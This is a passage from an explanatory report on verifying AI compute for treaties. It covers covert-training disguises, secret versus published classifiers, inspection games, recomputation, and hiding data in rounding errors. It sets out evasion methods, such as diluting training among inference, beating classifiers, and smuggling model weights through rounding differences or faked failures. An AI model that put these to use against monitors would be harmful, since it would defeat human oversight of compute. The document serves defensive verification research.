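10²⁶ / (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

The table adds two kinds of disguise, one after the other.

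| How the operator trains | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Openly, on all the machine time | 29 days |
| Diluted, with training on one-tenth of the machine time | 290 days |
| Diluted, and with a learning cost of 93% | **560 days** |

The last row assumes that the two slowdowns multiply, which they might not. Kimpson and colleagues measured the 93% on a very small model, for a disguise aimed at a building's power meter, and nobody has measured it together with dilution. Dilution with inference weakens the training rhythm by itself, so the cheater might need less variation in step size and lose less learning. The two methods could also interfere with each other and slow training more than the table suggests. With the tuned figure of 81%, the total would be about 520 days.

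The one-tenth share is also only an illustration, and a cheater who needed much less cover would finish far sooner. Gargiulo and Kulp measured slowdowns of 28–69% from disguises on a single chip, which would stretch the 29 days to between 40 and 94, though the most effective of those disguises relied on LoRA.

How much a delay of this size matters depends on the cheater. A company racing its competitors could find its model obsolete before it was finished. A government whose rivals had all stopped training under a treaty would lose much less by waiting. Either operator could still use the other nine-tenths of its machine time to serve customers, so the delay might be the main drawback of dilution.

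The delay also gives the verifier more chances to catch the cheater. A 560-day run contains about 161,000 five-minute windows, compared with 8,300 in a 29-day run, and it leaves more time for an inspection or a whistleblower to expose the project. A cheater could shorten the run by using more chips, but finishing in 90 days with the same combined overhead would take about 620,000 of them.

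## Whether detection criteria should be secret or published

An operator that doesn't know how a classifier works can't easily search for a disguise that beats it, so a verifier might hope that no real cheater will get the access that a red team gets. Rahman and Tajdari nevertheless released their classifier and the source code for their disguised workloads, and invited other researchers to publish ways of defeating it.

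Keeping the detection criteria secret makes it harder for a cheater to find a way to disguise training that evades them. But publishing them lets outsiders find flaws early, and a government accused of secret training will want to examine the test behind the accusation.

### What secrecy can protect

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs advised armies to assume that the enemy would capture their cipher system, and to make its security depend only on the key, which is easy to change. Engineers now call this Kerckhoffs's principle, and it is the usual argument against secret security methods.

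The principle that an encryption method can be public as long as its key is secret applies only partly to classifiers. A key is a string of random digits, so someone who knows the method still has to guess it, and the owner can replace it in seconds. A classifier has no equivalent, because its rules reflect real differences between training and inference, and anyone who records similar jobs can build a similar classifier. Gargiulo and Kulp published all 1,610 of their recordings, and Kimpson used them to rebuild the detector with only a modest loss of accuracy. A cheater could practice evading detection on such a copy.

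People can also infer a secret rule from the decisions it produces. Hardt and colleagues warned of this in a 2016 paper on people who game classifiers, writing that "secrecy is not a robust solution to the problem". *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) describes how volunteers in Germany collected people's credit records to work out the secret formula of the credit-scoring company SCHUFA. A monitored operator would likewise learn something about the detection criteria each time inspectors followed up on a job or ignored one.

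Keeping the criteria secret could still help for a while, and a few months of secrecy might be enough to last through an entire covert training run. But the verifier may never find out that the criteria have leaked, so it is safer to assume that the cheater knows the classifier and to treat any secrecy as a bonus.

### Announcing a random inspection

Inspection games are mathematical models of an inspector with limited resources and a party that may break a rule. A main result is that the inspector can gain by announcing how often it will inspect.

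Suppose a verifier decides each month whether to inspect a data center, while the operator decides whether to train in secret. An inspection lowers the verifier's payoff by 2 and catches secret training 80% of the time. Secret training lowers the verifier's payoff by 50 if it stays hidden and by 25 if inspectors find it. The operator gains 20 if the training stays hidden and loses 30 if inspectors find it. These numbers are invented. The table shows the verifier's average payoff, followed by the operator's.

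| | Operator complies | Operator trains secretly |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier inspects | −2, 0 | −32, −20 |
| Verifier does not inspect | 0, 0 | −50, +20 |

If the two sides choose at the same time, neither can settle on a fixed plan. A verifier that expected compliance would skip inspection to save its cost, and an operator that expected no inspection would cheat. In equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its plan alone, the verifier inspects half the time and the operator cheats 10% of the time. The verifier loses 5 a month on average.

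Now suppose the verifier announces that it will toss a coin each month and inspect if it lands heads. Cheating then earns the operator ½ × 20 − ½ × 20 = 0 on average, the same as complying, and a slightly higher inspection rate would make cheating worse than complying. The operator complies, and the verifier loses only about 1 a month, the average cost of its inspections. It inspects about as often as before, but it can no longer choose to skip an inspection because it expects compliance.

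von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, proves this result for a general class of two-by-two games and traces the idea to work by Maschler in 1966. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995), in *Inspection Games*, call the announcing inspector a leader. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, build the same assumption into their models of safeguards, where the inspector notifies the other side of its procedures.

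The operator has to believe the announcement, but might doubt it because the verifier could save money by secretly skipping inspections. Von Stengel suggests using a roulette wheel or another random device whose odds can be verified.

The operator also must not see an inspection coming. In *Applications of Inspection Games*, Avenhaus (2004) calculated how often Munich's transit system should check tickets and found that the actual rate was close to this. Yet the inspectors collected only about half of what they cost, partly, Avenhaus suggests, because habitual fare dodgers often recognized them in time.

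Inspections also shouldn't run out, because in von Stengel's version with many rounds, the inspected party complies while any inspections remain and cheats once the inspector has used them all. Treaty negotiators have proposed fixed quotas of inspections. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. They never agreed on a complete ban, and that year's treaty didn't cover underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

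These results support announcing the inspection rate, but they take the detection rate as given. In the example,

inspection rate needed = 0.4 / detection rate.

To deter the operator from cheating, the verifier has to inspect half the time if the detection rate is 80%, and 80% of the time if it is 50%. Below 40%, even constant inspection won't be enough. If publishing the classifier helped the operator find a disguise that cut detection to 30%, announcing the odds of an inspection would no longer deter cheating.

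Avenhaus gives the general condition for constant inspection to work. The detection rate has to exceed

gain from hidden cheating / (gain from hidden cheating + loss if caught).

A government that expected secret training to bring a lasting lead over its rivals might value the training at nine times the penalty. The detection rate would then have to exceed 90% to deter it.

Avenhaus also considers false alarms, which harm both sides. If the verifier can choose whether to check, full compliance is no longer stable, because checking a compliant operator can only produce false alarms. Compliance becomes stable again if the verifier always checks and credibly announces its false-alarm rate. This is an argument for publishing the alarm threshold, provided the operator can't use it to design a better disguise.

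### Publishing a rule that people will game

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt et al., 2015) deals more directly with disguise. In its model, one player publishes a classifier, and the other can then change its own features, at a cost, to get the result it wants.

Suppose a bank wants to lend to people with a true score of at least 50, and applicants are willing to raise their scores by up to 10 points, for example by opening extra credit cards. If the bank publishes a cutoff of 50, people with true scores as low as 40 will get loans. If it publishes a cutoff of 60, only people with a true score of at least 50 can reach it. The public rule then selects the right borrowers, but those with true scores between 50 and 60 have to inflate their scores to qualify.

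If a verifier knew how far a cheater could afford to shift the classifier's readings, it could similarly set the threshold so that even the best affordable disguise triggered an alarm. However, researchers have barely measured what disguises cost, and the stricter threshold would also flag some honest services unless they changed how they ran. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) also describes finding the best possible rule as computationally intractable in general, although Hardt and colleagues found nearly optimal rules for a natural class of cost functions.

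Ghalme and colleagues asked what happens if the bank uses such a rule but hides it. Applicants then have to estimate the cutoff from other people's results. The "price of opacity" is

error rate with a hidden rule − error rate with a published rule.

On 20,222 loan records from the lending site Prosper, keeping the decision rule secret raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen only a few results, and still by about 4 points when each had seen 4,096. In a simpler simulation, the increase leveled off at about 30 points, even though the applicants' estimates of the rule were by then nearly perfect. Small errors in the estimate can affect many applicants because people raise their scores only as far as they think they need to. Someone who thinks a cutoff of 60 is 59 stops at 59 and gets rejected.

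The strength of this case for publication depends on whom the errors affect. In this model, hiding the rule never admits an applicant whom the published rule would reject, because an applicant who can't reach the cutoff when it is public can't reach it by guessing either. The added errors are rejections of good borrowers who fall just short of the cutoff.

A verifier succeeds when a cheater narrowly fails to pass as inference. Most honest operators wouldn't need to change anything, as long as the classifier recognizes ordinary serving. Keeping the criteria secret could then add little classification error or even reduce it, as Ghalme and colleagues found in some of their experiments. Their results count against secret criteria mainly where honest operators have to change their work to pass.

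### What test-ban monitors and tax collectors disclose

Nuclear-test monitoring is the clearest precedent for publication. The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* lists the monitoring stations, and *Annex 2 to the Protocol* lists measurements that the treaty's data center can use to screen out events that are clearly not nuclear explosions. One criterion compares waves that travel through the Earth with waves that travel along its surface, because earthquakes tend to produce stronger surface waves than explosions do. The data center screens out an event if

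body-wave magnitude − surface-wave magnitude + 1.96 × uncertainty < 0.64.

Anyone with the readings can check the result, as Alvizuri, Kvaerna and Dando (2023) did for mines in Sweden, the United States and Russia in *Seismic source characterization and screening for three mining events*. The rule screened out the Russian event and left the Swedish one as a possible explosion, but there was too little data to apply it to the American one. *Towards a physical understanding of the mb:Ms Event Screening Criterion* describes a more serious weakness. Three North Korean nuclear tests produced stronger surface waves than other explosions of similar size, which made them look more like earthquakes. The physical basis of the criterion is still not fully understood.

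The data center also screens events cautiously. Villagrán, Mialle and Graham report in *Statistical Comparison between the SSEB and the REB* that it screens out about 32% of events. Another 35% are too weak for the criteria, 19% lack enough data and 14% don't qualify for removal, so they all stay on the list. The center calculates another criterion but doesn't use it, because a working group decided that it might screen out a real explosion.

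Publishing the criteria used to screen for underground explosions is less risky than publishing a workload classifier's would be, because a state can't reshape an explosion as easily as a programmer can reshape a training job. The screening also involves no accusation, since it only removes events that look natural, and governments judge the rest.

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) publishes much less. It scores tax returns with formulas known as the discriminant function, or DIF. An archived IRS (2006) manual explains that a higher score generally means a return is more worth auditing, and it names the research data used to develop the formulas, but the formulas are secret. In legal advice on a disclosure request, the IRS (2019) said that a statute allowed it to withhold even an individual score.

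Outsiders still review the system. TIGTA, the inspector general for tax administration, has examined how the IRS uses DIF to select returns. After members of Congress raised concerns about the selection process, GAO covered it in *Tax Administration* (1999). The IRS itself released a study in which experts reviewed returns that a newer formula had scored high or low, to see whether the formula could identify unreported income.

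Secrecy about how the IRS scores tax returns is tolerable because the score only decides which returns get extra attention. An auditor then has to find an actual error in the taxpayer's records, and the taxpayer can dispute it. A treaty could likewise use a partly secret rule for choosing where to inspect and a public standard for proving a violation. But government auditors can examine the IRS's methods. Two rival states have no authority above them to do this, so they would need a joint body that both trusted with the secret.

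An inspector may check a nuclear weapon by comparing its radiation with a template recorded from a genuine warhead, but the readings are secret because they could reveal how the weapon works. Engineers therefore designed information barriers, sealed devices that take the reading and show only a green or red light. The two sides can agree on the criterion openly while the device hides the data. An AI verifier may need something similar, since measurements from outside a chip can reveal details of the model running on it.

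### Keeping only part of the system secret

A verifier could publish its method but hide the alarm threshold. The cheater would then have to aim for a wider safety margin, which would probably take more resources. But the monitored side might suspect the verifier of moving the threshold to suit an accusation. To address this, the verifier could leave a sealed copy of the threshold with a neutral party before monitoring starts, to be opened in a dispute. Hiding the threshold also excludes one side from an important decision. Daley argues that the numbers three and seven in 1963 were political judgments about how much uncertainty each government could accept, and an alarm threshold is the same kind of judgment.

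**Sensor placement** is harder to hide, because an operator would notice a probe on its power cables. The verifier could attach an identical sealed box to every cable and put working probes in only some of the boxes. This would mainly deter a cheater who planned to move training to unmonitored chips.

**Sampling times** are the closest thing to a key, because the verifier can draw them at random and replace them at no cost. Suppose an operator trains during 10% of the hours in a year and the verifier can check only 30 of those hours. If the operator knows which ones, it will never get caught. If the verifier picks them at random and each check detects training 80% of the time, the chance of at least one detection is

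1 − (1 − 0.1 × 0.8)³⁰ = 92%.

If a disguise has cut the detection rate to 5%, the same 30 checks find training only 14% of the time. Random timing prevents the operator from dodging the checks, but it doesn't make the classifier any better at detecting disguised training.

Avenhaus and Krieger (2011) model unannounced inspections at European nuclear facilities, a real version of this idea. A verifier with continuous sensors doesn't have to choose when to measure, but it still has to choose which alarms to investigate. In *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019), the defender chooses alerts at random, and can do so after all of a round's alerts have arrived. The attacker knows the odds that each kind of alert will be investigated but never sees which ones are chosen. A facility with thousands of false alarms an hour would need a rule like this.

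The verifier could also rotate classifiers. Suppose it has three, and each catches 10% of the training disguised specifically against it and 95% of other training. The operator disguises its training against one of them, and the verifier picks a classifier at random each day. Average detection is about 67% if the disguise works only against its target, but 10% if it fools all three. The verifier could also save its recordings and run all three classifiers on them, but the false alarms would add up.

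*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) shows that a randomized classifier can be more accurate than any fixed one. But once others have responded to the announced probabilities, the classifier's owner has an incentive to depart from them. Rotating detection criteria at random therefore requires a draw that others can verify, as random inspections do.

Alternatively, each side could build its own classifier from shared recordings. Neither would have to trust the other's rule or reveal its own. If one side raised an alarm, other countries could run their classifiers on the same measurements, which would be more convincing than one government's secret result. But the operator could also use the shared recordings to build a classifier and test its disguises against it.

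The last option is a **jointly trusted device** that outputs only a yes or no. Baker and colleagues propose devices that both sides vet and that analyze chip data confidentially. This would protect the operator's models and code, but it wouldn't necessarily keep the detection rule secret, because an operator that vets the device learns how it works. An operator that could freely test jobs on the device could keep changing a disguise until it passed. The device should therefore report rarely, and only on work that the operator has already done.

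### Whether a disguise carries over

The value of rotation and private classifiers depends on whether a disguise designed to beat one classifier also beats another. No study of AI training has measured this directly.

The closest evidence comes from Rahman and Tajdari's white-box round, where the lowest detection rate was higher for the retrained classifier than for the version the attacker had studied. The retrained classifier had learned from related disguises, so its higher rate may not mean that disguises work less well on a classifier the attacker hasn't studied. The result also doesn't show how an independently built classifier would have done.

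However, diluted LoRA was the hardest disguise for both the telemetry classifier and the current probe to detect, so the two kinds of sensor may share a weakness.

Testing directly whether secrecy helps would be fairly simple. Researchers would build several classifiers from separate recordings, some with different features or sensors, and set them all to the same false-alarm rate. They would give one classifier to a red team, which would design disguises against it, and then test those disguises on the others. A second team could receive only yes-or-no results, to show how many decisions a cheater must see before it can beat a hidden classifier.

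If most disguises that fooled one classifier also fooled others, rotating classifiers would add little protection, and publishing them would do little harm because a cheater could already practice on a homemade copy. If few did, a secret or rotating classifier could be worth the distrust it causes.

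## Checking declared work instead of guessing its type

With recomputation, the verifier doesn't have to choose between keeping its detection criteria secret and publishing them. The operator declares what its chips did, and the verifier reruns a random sample of the declared work and checks whether the results match. The verifier can publish the whole procedure, because knowing it doesn't help an operator produce the output of a model it never ran.

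*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 MIRI working paper by Cankaya, describes a full system of this kind. Cankaya expects that coarse facts, such as total training computation or the ratio of training to inference, won't be enough to stop covert AI development or use. Rival governments might also agree to run only approved models, or to forbid uses such as fraud. Even a perfect workload classifier would miss a banned model being served, because it would correctly label the work as inference.

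### From the tap to the comparison

The system relies on hashes. A hash is a short string computed from a piece of data, and in practice nobody can find different data with the same hash. An operator that hands over a hash has therefore committed itself to the data without revealing it. The check has five steps:

1. A network tap copies everything that enters or leaves a group of chips. For inference, the group can be as small as a few hundred chips. Cankaya and colleagues would place their gateway just inside the point where the facility decrypts incoming traffic, so that it records readable requests and answers.
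2. The tap hashes the traffic and sends the verifier only the hashes. The operator keeps the data, along with a list of which hashes belong to which job.
3. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random and the operator has to produce the matching data. If the data is missing or has a different hash, the operator fails.
4. Computers in a sealed room inside the facility rerun the declared model on the recorded request.
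5. They compare the result with the recorded answer, check the job against the agreement's rules and release a short verdict.

Neither side has to trust the other's electronics. A passive splitter, essentially two glass fibers fused together, gives the operator a copy of everything the tap sends out, so the operator can confirm that the tap sends only correct hashes. The sealed room contains at least three separate computers, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party, and no verdict leaves the room until their results match. The AI chips that do the heavy recomputation don't have to be trusted. A simpler trusted machine gives them the inputs but withholds the recorded answer, so a sabotaged chip can't repeat it.

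Mimicry doesn't help against this check. Suppose an operator declares that a chip spent an hour serving a large model, but it spent half of that hour training. The chip produced only half an hour of answers. The operator can declare only those and leave half an hour unexplained, or make up the rest, perhaps with a smaller and faster model, but the made-up answers wouldn't match the declared model's. This check doesn't use the chip's power trace, whereas Kimpson's signature check compares a job with its declaration only through its electrical pattern, which a cheater might imitate.

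### How many records to check

Suppose the operator has filed n records, of which m are false, and the verifier checks k of them at random. If k is much smaller than n, the chance of finding at least one false record is very nearly

1 − (1 − m/n)ᵏ.

With 1,000 false records in a million, 3,000 checks give a 95% chance. With a million false records in a billion, the same 3,000 checks give the same chance, because only the false share matters. Cankaya gives these figures:

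| Records checked | Chance of a catch if 1% are false | Chance of a catch if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Nearly 100% | 95% |

Sampling is unlikely to find a single false record. If only one of a million records is false, 3,000 checks have a 0.3% chance of finding it. But hiding a large training run would take many false records, because training uses a lot of machine time. At the speed assumed earlier, 100,000 chips perform about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. Even 0.1% of that is 3.1 × 10²³ operations, about a third of the level at which MIRI's draft treaty bans a run. About 33 checks a day, or 3,000 over the 90 days, could therefore limit falsified work to roughly that amount, if every record covers an equal share of the computation and every check of a false record exposes it.

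Hardware and software faults can make honest records fail their checks. If one honest record in 1,000 failed this way, 3,000 checks would turn up about three mismatches, as many as the verifier would expect from an operator that had falsified 0.1% of its records. The verifier couldn't tell the cause from a mismatch alone, and Cankaya warns that a cheater could blame a malfunction. The two sides would need to measure the ordinary fault rate beforehand and agree on how to investigate mismatches above that rate.

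### Rounding errors that can carry messages

Rerunning a model often gives slightly different numbers, because computers round after each addition and the result can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00 after rounding, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total then rounds to 1.01. A chip may change the order when it processes a different number of requests together, and the small difference that results can change which token the model picks.

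If the verifier tolerates such differences, the operator can hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token would remain available for this. For 200,000 GPUs generating 2,000 tokens per second each, that is 40 megabits (5 MB) per second, enough to smuggle out a 1 TB model in under three days. It is also close to the 6.4 MB per second that each group needed for sparse updates in the earlier example of low-communication training. This rate is a worst case, since chips serving at full capacity would have no time left to train.

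Cankaya proposes that the operator log everything that affects rounding: the type of chip, the exact weights, how the model is divided among chips, the software versions and the number of requests in each batch. Only the number of requests changes while a service runs. With this log, the verifier can reproduce the original arithmetic exactly, even on different hardware. Cankaya has demonstrated this on a 4-billion-parameter model, using an emulator that still needs to be much faster.

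### Computation that leaves no record

A more basic limit is that recomputation tests only the work the operator declared. An operator could truthfully declare all its inference and use the remaining machine time for training. The tap would record nothing from that training unless the results left the monitored group.

Getting a whole model out would be difficult if the taps and the building were secure. Cankaya thinks defenders could hold radio, power-line and similar leaks below the kilobits-per-second range. At 1,000 bits per second, sending out a 1 TB model would take about 250 years. Research results are much smaller, and Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator could signal about 1,000 bits a day by faking hardware failures alone, possibly enough to report whether dozens of small training experiments had worked. They therefore think the main remaining risk is hidden computation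 combined with very faint signaling, and say that stopping it requires a separate check on how busy the chips are.

To make that check, the verifier could work out how much of each chip's time and memory the replayed jobs needed, then ask about the rest. Or it could extend Monfared and colleagues' memory test to fill all of the chips' memory, which would erase any hidden model. Cankaya estimates that wiping a whole group of servers would take tens of minutes for working memory and hours for disks.

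Neither method covers chips the verifier doesn't know about.

### What classifiers still offer

Classifiers have some practical advantages over recomputation. Recomputation puts model weights and customers' conversations in a room with computers that the verifier controls, and Cankaya says that a leak of even a few bits could matter. Recomputation also needs guards, taps on every outside link and long-term storage of the traffic. A meter on a building's power supply needs no access to code or data, costs much less and could be installed sooner, since utilities already use suitable instruments. These advantages are smaller for chip-level sensors, which reveal more or depend on trusted readings.

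A stronger argument for classifiers is that they don't depend on a declaration. A power meter responds to all the work a chip does, including work with no record, where recomputation is weakest. A verifier with both could use recomputation to account for most of the machine time and classifiers to check the rest. Rerunning the declared work would also reduce the amount of hidden computation consistent with a power reading.

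Baker and colleagues' 2025 proposal combines methods in this way, using six largely independent layers. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate devices (network taps and analog sensors), and three rely on people, through means such as whistleblowing and staff interviews. Hiding training from a power sensor doesn't help a false answer pass a check of the declared work, so these two layers are less likely to fail together than two sensors that both measure current. An operator could still get past both if it trained during time it hadn't declared, didn't send the results out, and disguised the training well enough.

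### Auditing a company's own records

Another approach starts from AI companies' own records of their computing. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that companies regularly publish how they divide their computing between research, safety work and customers, and that outside auditors check the figures. The auditors would have to confirm that the computing they can see matches the claimed division and that there is none they can't see.

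*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that a company log each job's GPU-hours, owner, chip type and time, and the code, data or model involved. AI classifiers and human reviewers would then sort the jobs by whether they help make models more capable. The company might publish totals every two weeks, with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it says don't improve capabilities.

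This method sorts work by purpose, so it can handle cases that a physical sensor can't. Generating text for reinforcement learning, for example, counts as internal inference that improves a model. However, auditors have to see much more of the company's business, and some cases require judgment.

Dean and Larsen think their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They argue that additional audit measures could keep the error to about 6% even with that incentive. They estimated this figure by considering how the measures would fare against a list of possible attacks, such as using outside computing or mislabeling research, rather than by running a trial audit.

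A 6% error would be tolerable for some rules but not others. In their example, a slowdown cuts capabilities research from 66% of a company's computing to 20%. If the error is six percentage points of the total, the true share could be 26%, still far below 66%. But 6% of 100,000 chips could perform about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, nearly 19 times the level at which MIRI's draft would ban a training run.

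### Whether to verify only inference

Inference is easier to check than training because a group of a few hundred chips can serve a model with only modest traffic crossing the group's boundary. For training, Cankaya says, the monitored group may have to include the entire cluster, or else the taps must handle the much faster links inside it. Some researchers therefore want to start with inference-only verification, which would establish that monitored chips only run permitted models. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, from Amodo, a company developing such tools, lists this claim among those that operators could eventually prove.

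Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, cautions against putting most of the technical and political effort into that approach. Lui doesn't consider it useless or argue for going straight to training verification, which would check that training stays within agreed limits. Training verification is probably harder, but it would let some training continue. The AI 2040 plan, which Lui discusses, would start with inference-only verification and introduce verified training later.

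Inference-only verification suits a treaty that pauses all training on monitored chips. MIRI's draft treaty lets smaller training runs continue, so it would need either training verification or separate, closely inspected sites for those runs.

Inference-only verification may not be strong enough to enforce a pause yet either. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes several thresholds, any one of which would probably make training infeasible with current algorithms. One is wiping memory every few minutes, whereas Cankaya's estimate is tens of minutes. Another is cutting the hidden capacity of recomputed outputs below 0.01%. Cankaya and colleagues allow for 0.1 bits per token, which is about 0.5% of what a token can carry, so if the two percentages measure the same thing, the leak would have to shrink about fiftyfold. The post estimates that such measures would take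 around a year to implement, and its author knew of no prototype that reached the thresholds.

### How ready the parts are

Cryptography might eventually replace the sealed room. A zero-knowledge proof lets an operator show, without revealing the weights, that a committed model produced an answer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, one such system, and suggests it could help verify limits on AI development. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times.

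That is too much computing for every request but may be practical for a sample. If a proof takes 95 times as much computing as an ordinary request of the same size, 3,000 proofs would take about as much as 285,000 such requests, or 1.7% of an average day's requests on the commercial platform whose records Nixon and colleagues published. Like recomputation, the proofs would miss undeclared work, because they cover only declared answers.

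| Component | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Network taps | Stock exchanges and telecom companies use them, but nobody has tested a version that two rival states could both trust |
| Gateway that removes hidden messages | Researchers have built one from a network switch; Cankaya and colleagues' design exists only on paper and in a slow simulation |
| Exact recomputation | Works on a small model, slowly |
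| Sealed room with three computers | A design, with simpler precedents in nuclear inspection |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | A working prototype with high overhead |
| Memory wiping | Early experiments |
| Accounting for spare capacity | Research in progress |
| Blocking of radio and power-line leaks | Secure rooms exist, but not in a form that manufacturers could mass-produce for data centers |

Supporters of a treaty disagree about whether it has to wait for these tools. David (in Somerville) (2026) judges in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a training pause agreed today would probably mean shutting data centers down and relying on inspectors and satellites, and that the tools would let them run again. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that governments could start without the tools by placing American and Chinese inspectors inside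 the leading AI companies, with broad physical access and permission to read messages, code and chip telemetry. That would avoid years of engineering, but each government would have to let its rival's inspectors read its leading companies' internal records.
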